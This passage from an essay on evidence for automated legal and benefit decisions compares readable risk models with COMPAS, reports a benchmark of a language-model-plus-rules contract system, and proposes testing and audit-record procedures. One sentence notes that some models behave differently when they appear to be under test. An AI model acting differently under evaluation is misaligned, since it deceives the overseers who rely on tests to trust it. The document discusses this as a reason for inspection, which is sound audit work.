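| Kentucky | 0.7 to 0.9 points | 0.4 to 1.5 points |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. A gap of one point therefore means one more wrongly ranked pair in a hundred. In Florida, the best readable models also beat COMPAS on most tasks.

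An agency that tries one readable method and finds it inaccurate has not shown that it needs a black box, because another readable method might do better. Zeng and colleagues found that they could not tune two established methods designed for readability to give good results, and in Kentucky the scoring method RiskSLIM did worse than the other readable models. Reoffending may be a favourable example for readable methods, because nobody predicts it very well and complicated models can add little accuracy.

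A model that only adds up points for each fact can't represent some rules. To represent the distance condition of the hospital-visit benefit, it needs an added entry for the combination of distance and patient type. But an official could check for that entry by reading the model, without a special test.

These models need facts already entered in a table. They can't read a witness statement or draft a judgment, so Rudin's argument is much stronger for benefits and risk scores than for the drafting tools courts have begun to use.

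### Language models that translate, rules that decide

A system can also use a language model to handle the text and explicit rules to determine the result. Kordjamshidi and colleagues had models translate the facts of tax cases for a program of hand-written rules. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026), a language model translates the rules as well, converting a contract once into a graph of conditions, brackets and formulas. For each later event, a smaller language model picks the relevant clause and passes the facts to a conventional program, which follows the graph and records each step.

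Sójka and Kowalczyk work for Delos AI, the company behind the system, and tested it on 400 artificial events under four commercial contracts. They gave the same events and the full contracts to GPT-5.2 (at two reasoning settings), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Contract | Possible decision paths | Language models alone | With explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 1 | 91–100% | 100% |
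| Municipal fees | 3 | 36–96% | 100% |
| Health plan | 5 | 69–91% | 100% |
| Transport rates | 76 | 22–46% | 98% |

Overall, the system was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 82.8% for the language models. The language models rarely made arithmetic errors. In 71% of their errors, they failed to track which condition applied, for example by charging the rate for a different weight class.

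Explicit rules don't prevent mistakes in the steps a language model still performs. Both of the system's errors came from the smaller model, which once picked the wrong clause and once passed on an incomplete set of facts. A mistake in translating the contract would be more serious, because the program would repeat it in every case until somebody noticed. The 99.5% figure probably describes a translation that people had already corrected, since expert review is the last stage of the company's process.

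Automatic checks catch some of these mistakes. The program rejects brackets that overlap and warns about gaps between them, so a translator of the hospital-visit benefit would have to decide whether exactly £3,000 counts as within the limit or over it. The program can't check whether that decision is correct. A lawyer has to compare it with the statute, which is possible when the rule is written out.

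The test was also easier than most legal work because the facts were supplied as data, so nobody had to find them in a long file. The system can't yet express standards such as "reasonable care" or rules that exceptions can override, so it would handle Dutch tort law poorly. It is best suited to benefit rules, tax, fees and deadlines.

### Five questions for choosing the evidence

The following procedure is our own proposal.

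1. What exactly does the agency want to claim? "This refusal was correct" requires only the file and the statute. "The system applies the age condition correctly" requires a dedicated test. "The system never uses nationality" covers every future case and requires much more.
2. Can someone write down the correct rationale? If they can write down all of it, the agency should consider programming the rule. If they can write down only part, the agency should test that part and limit its claim accordingly.
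3. Can the tests cover the cases? A complete run settles what the system will answer, while a clean random sample only limits how often it is likely to fail.
4. Did anyone have a motive to hide something, or a chance to train the system on the tests? If so, the agency needs cases that the supplier has never seen and should ask for the training data and the weights.
5. What does a wrong answer cost, and who would notice it? An agency can repay a wrongly refused travel benefit, but nobody can give back a year in prison. Errors that nobody is likely to appeal need more testing in advance.

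Inspection is most likely to be worth the effort when the claim covers cases that nobody can test, when someone may have hidden something, or when engineers have to repair a fault whose cause the tests haven't shown.

The agency can write down every condition of the hospital-visit benefit, so it should program the rule and have a lawyer check the program against the statute.

Suppose the agency has inherited one of Bench-Capon's networks and can't replace it yet. Testing every possible combination of inputs is impossible, but the agency can fix each of the 52 irrelevant inputs at one value, both in testing and in use. If it also rounds ages, distances and capital to whole numbers and sets a maximum for each, it can test every remaining combination in about 15 hours. If one of the 52 inputs was the closed office's code, that code could no longer affect anyone, because the network would never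 receive its real value.

After that run, the agency could learn nothing more about which claims the network approves by inspecting it. The arrangement is still a stopgap until the agency programs the rule.

No statute determines how likely a defendant is to reoffend, so nobody can write down the correct risk score. Whether the defendant reoffends is known only years later. People can still specify parts of the rationale, for instance that race must have no effect and that an extra conviction should never lower the score.

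A court should insist on a published formula, because readable models lose so little accuracy here and a defendant's liberty may be at stake. A defendant could then recalculate his own score, which Eric Loomis could not do. A supplier that wants to keep its formula secret should have to show, on the court's own data, that every readable alternative is substantially worse. Even with a readable formula, the court has to compare results between groups, and legislators or judges have to decide whether it is fair to count someone's youth against them.

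If a court already uses a secret score, it can at least have an independent expert test the running system.

A court that uses a language model to draft judgments can't write down the correct rationale for every motion or test the model on every possible case file, so it should make a narrower claim about the model. It might claim that, for one type of motion, swapping the order of the arguments or the parties' names rarely changes the proposed result, and state how often it does. The court would test this under realistic conditions, and would also change facts that ought to matter to see whether the result changes. The court can use explicit rules for deadlines, interest and fees, and leave only the surrounding text to the language model.

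Inspection is easiest to justify for this system because the supplier wants to sell it, public test cases may have been part of its training data, and some models behave differently when they appear to be under test. But a court can rarely get access to a commercial model's internals after signing the contract, so a court that wants to inspect them should negotiate access beforehand or choose a model with public weights. It should then try to confirm the inspector's findings by testing the model's drafts.

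A poor draft in a scheduling dispute wastes some time, but a mistake in a decision about detention or child custody could quickly do serious harm. In cases with that risk, none of this evidence is strong enough for a judge to rely on a draft without reading the file.

### What the record should contain

Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) offers a useful example from medicine. The researchers planted known flaws in prediction models and had a language model look for them using only queries. They fixed the rules for judging its reports before any run, and they list the prompts, replies, models and judging code among the paper's contributions.

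An agency could copy both ideas. It could give its testers a version of the benefit system with a deliberately wrong age limit, to see whether they find it, and it could set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. We suggest that the record also contain:

- the exact version of the system, with its settings, its prompt templates and any documents it looks up;
- the written rule, the date of the law it reflects, any disputed readings, and the name of the lawyer who approved it;
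- every test case with its expected answer, an explanation of how the testers chose it, and the number of times they ran it;
- every output, including failures and the results of tests that the agency later abandoned;
- who did the testing, who paid them, and what access they had to the model and its training data;
- every change to the system since the tests, and which tests the agency repeated afterwards.

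For a single decision, the opposing party needs the facts as the system received them, the output, and what the official did with it. A system of explicit rules can also provide the steps from the facts to the output. Sójka and Kowalczyk's program records the input values, the condition or bracket that matched, each part of a calculation, and the order of the clauses it used. A language model's stated reasons are not a record of the steps it took, so the court should keep the complete prompt and the unedited draft, which at least allow someone to run the case again.

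The checks will sometimes be hard to repeat. Suppliers withdraw old models, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the tested version available for as long as anyone can appeal. A language model can give different results for the same input, so the parties should compare how often each result occurs across many runs.

If the agency publishes its test cases, suppliers could train later versions of the system on them. The agency can instead deposit the cases with the court, show them to the opposing party in confidence, and write new ones for the next version. The opposing party should also be allowed to submit its own cases, since the agency's testers may have left out claimants like the one that party represents.
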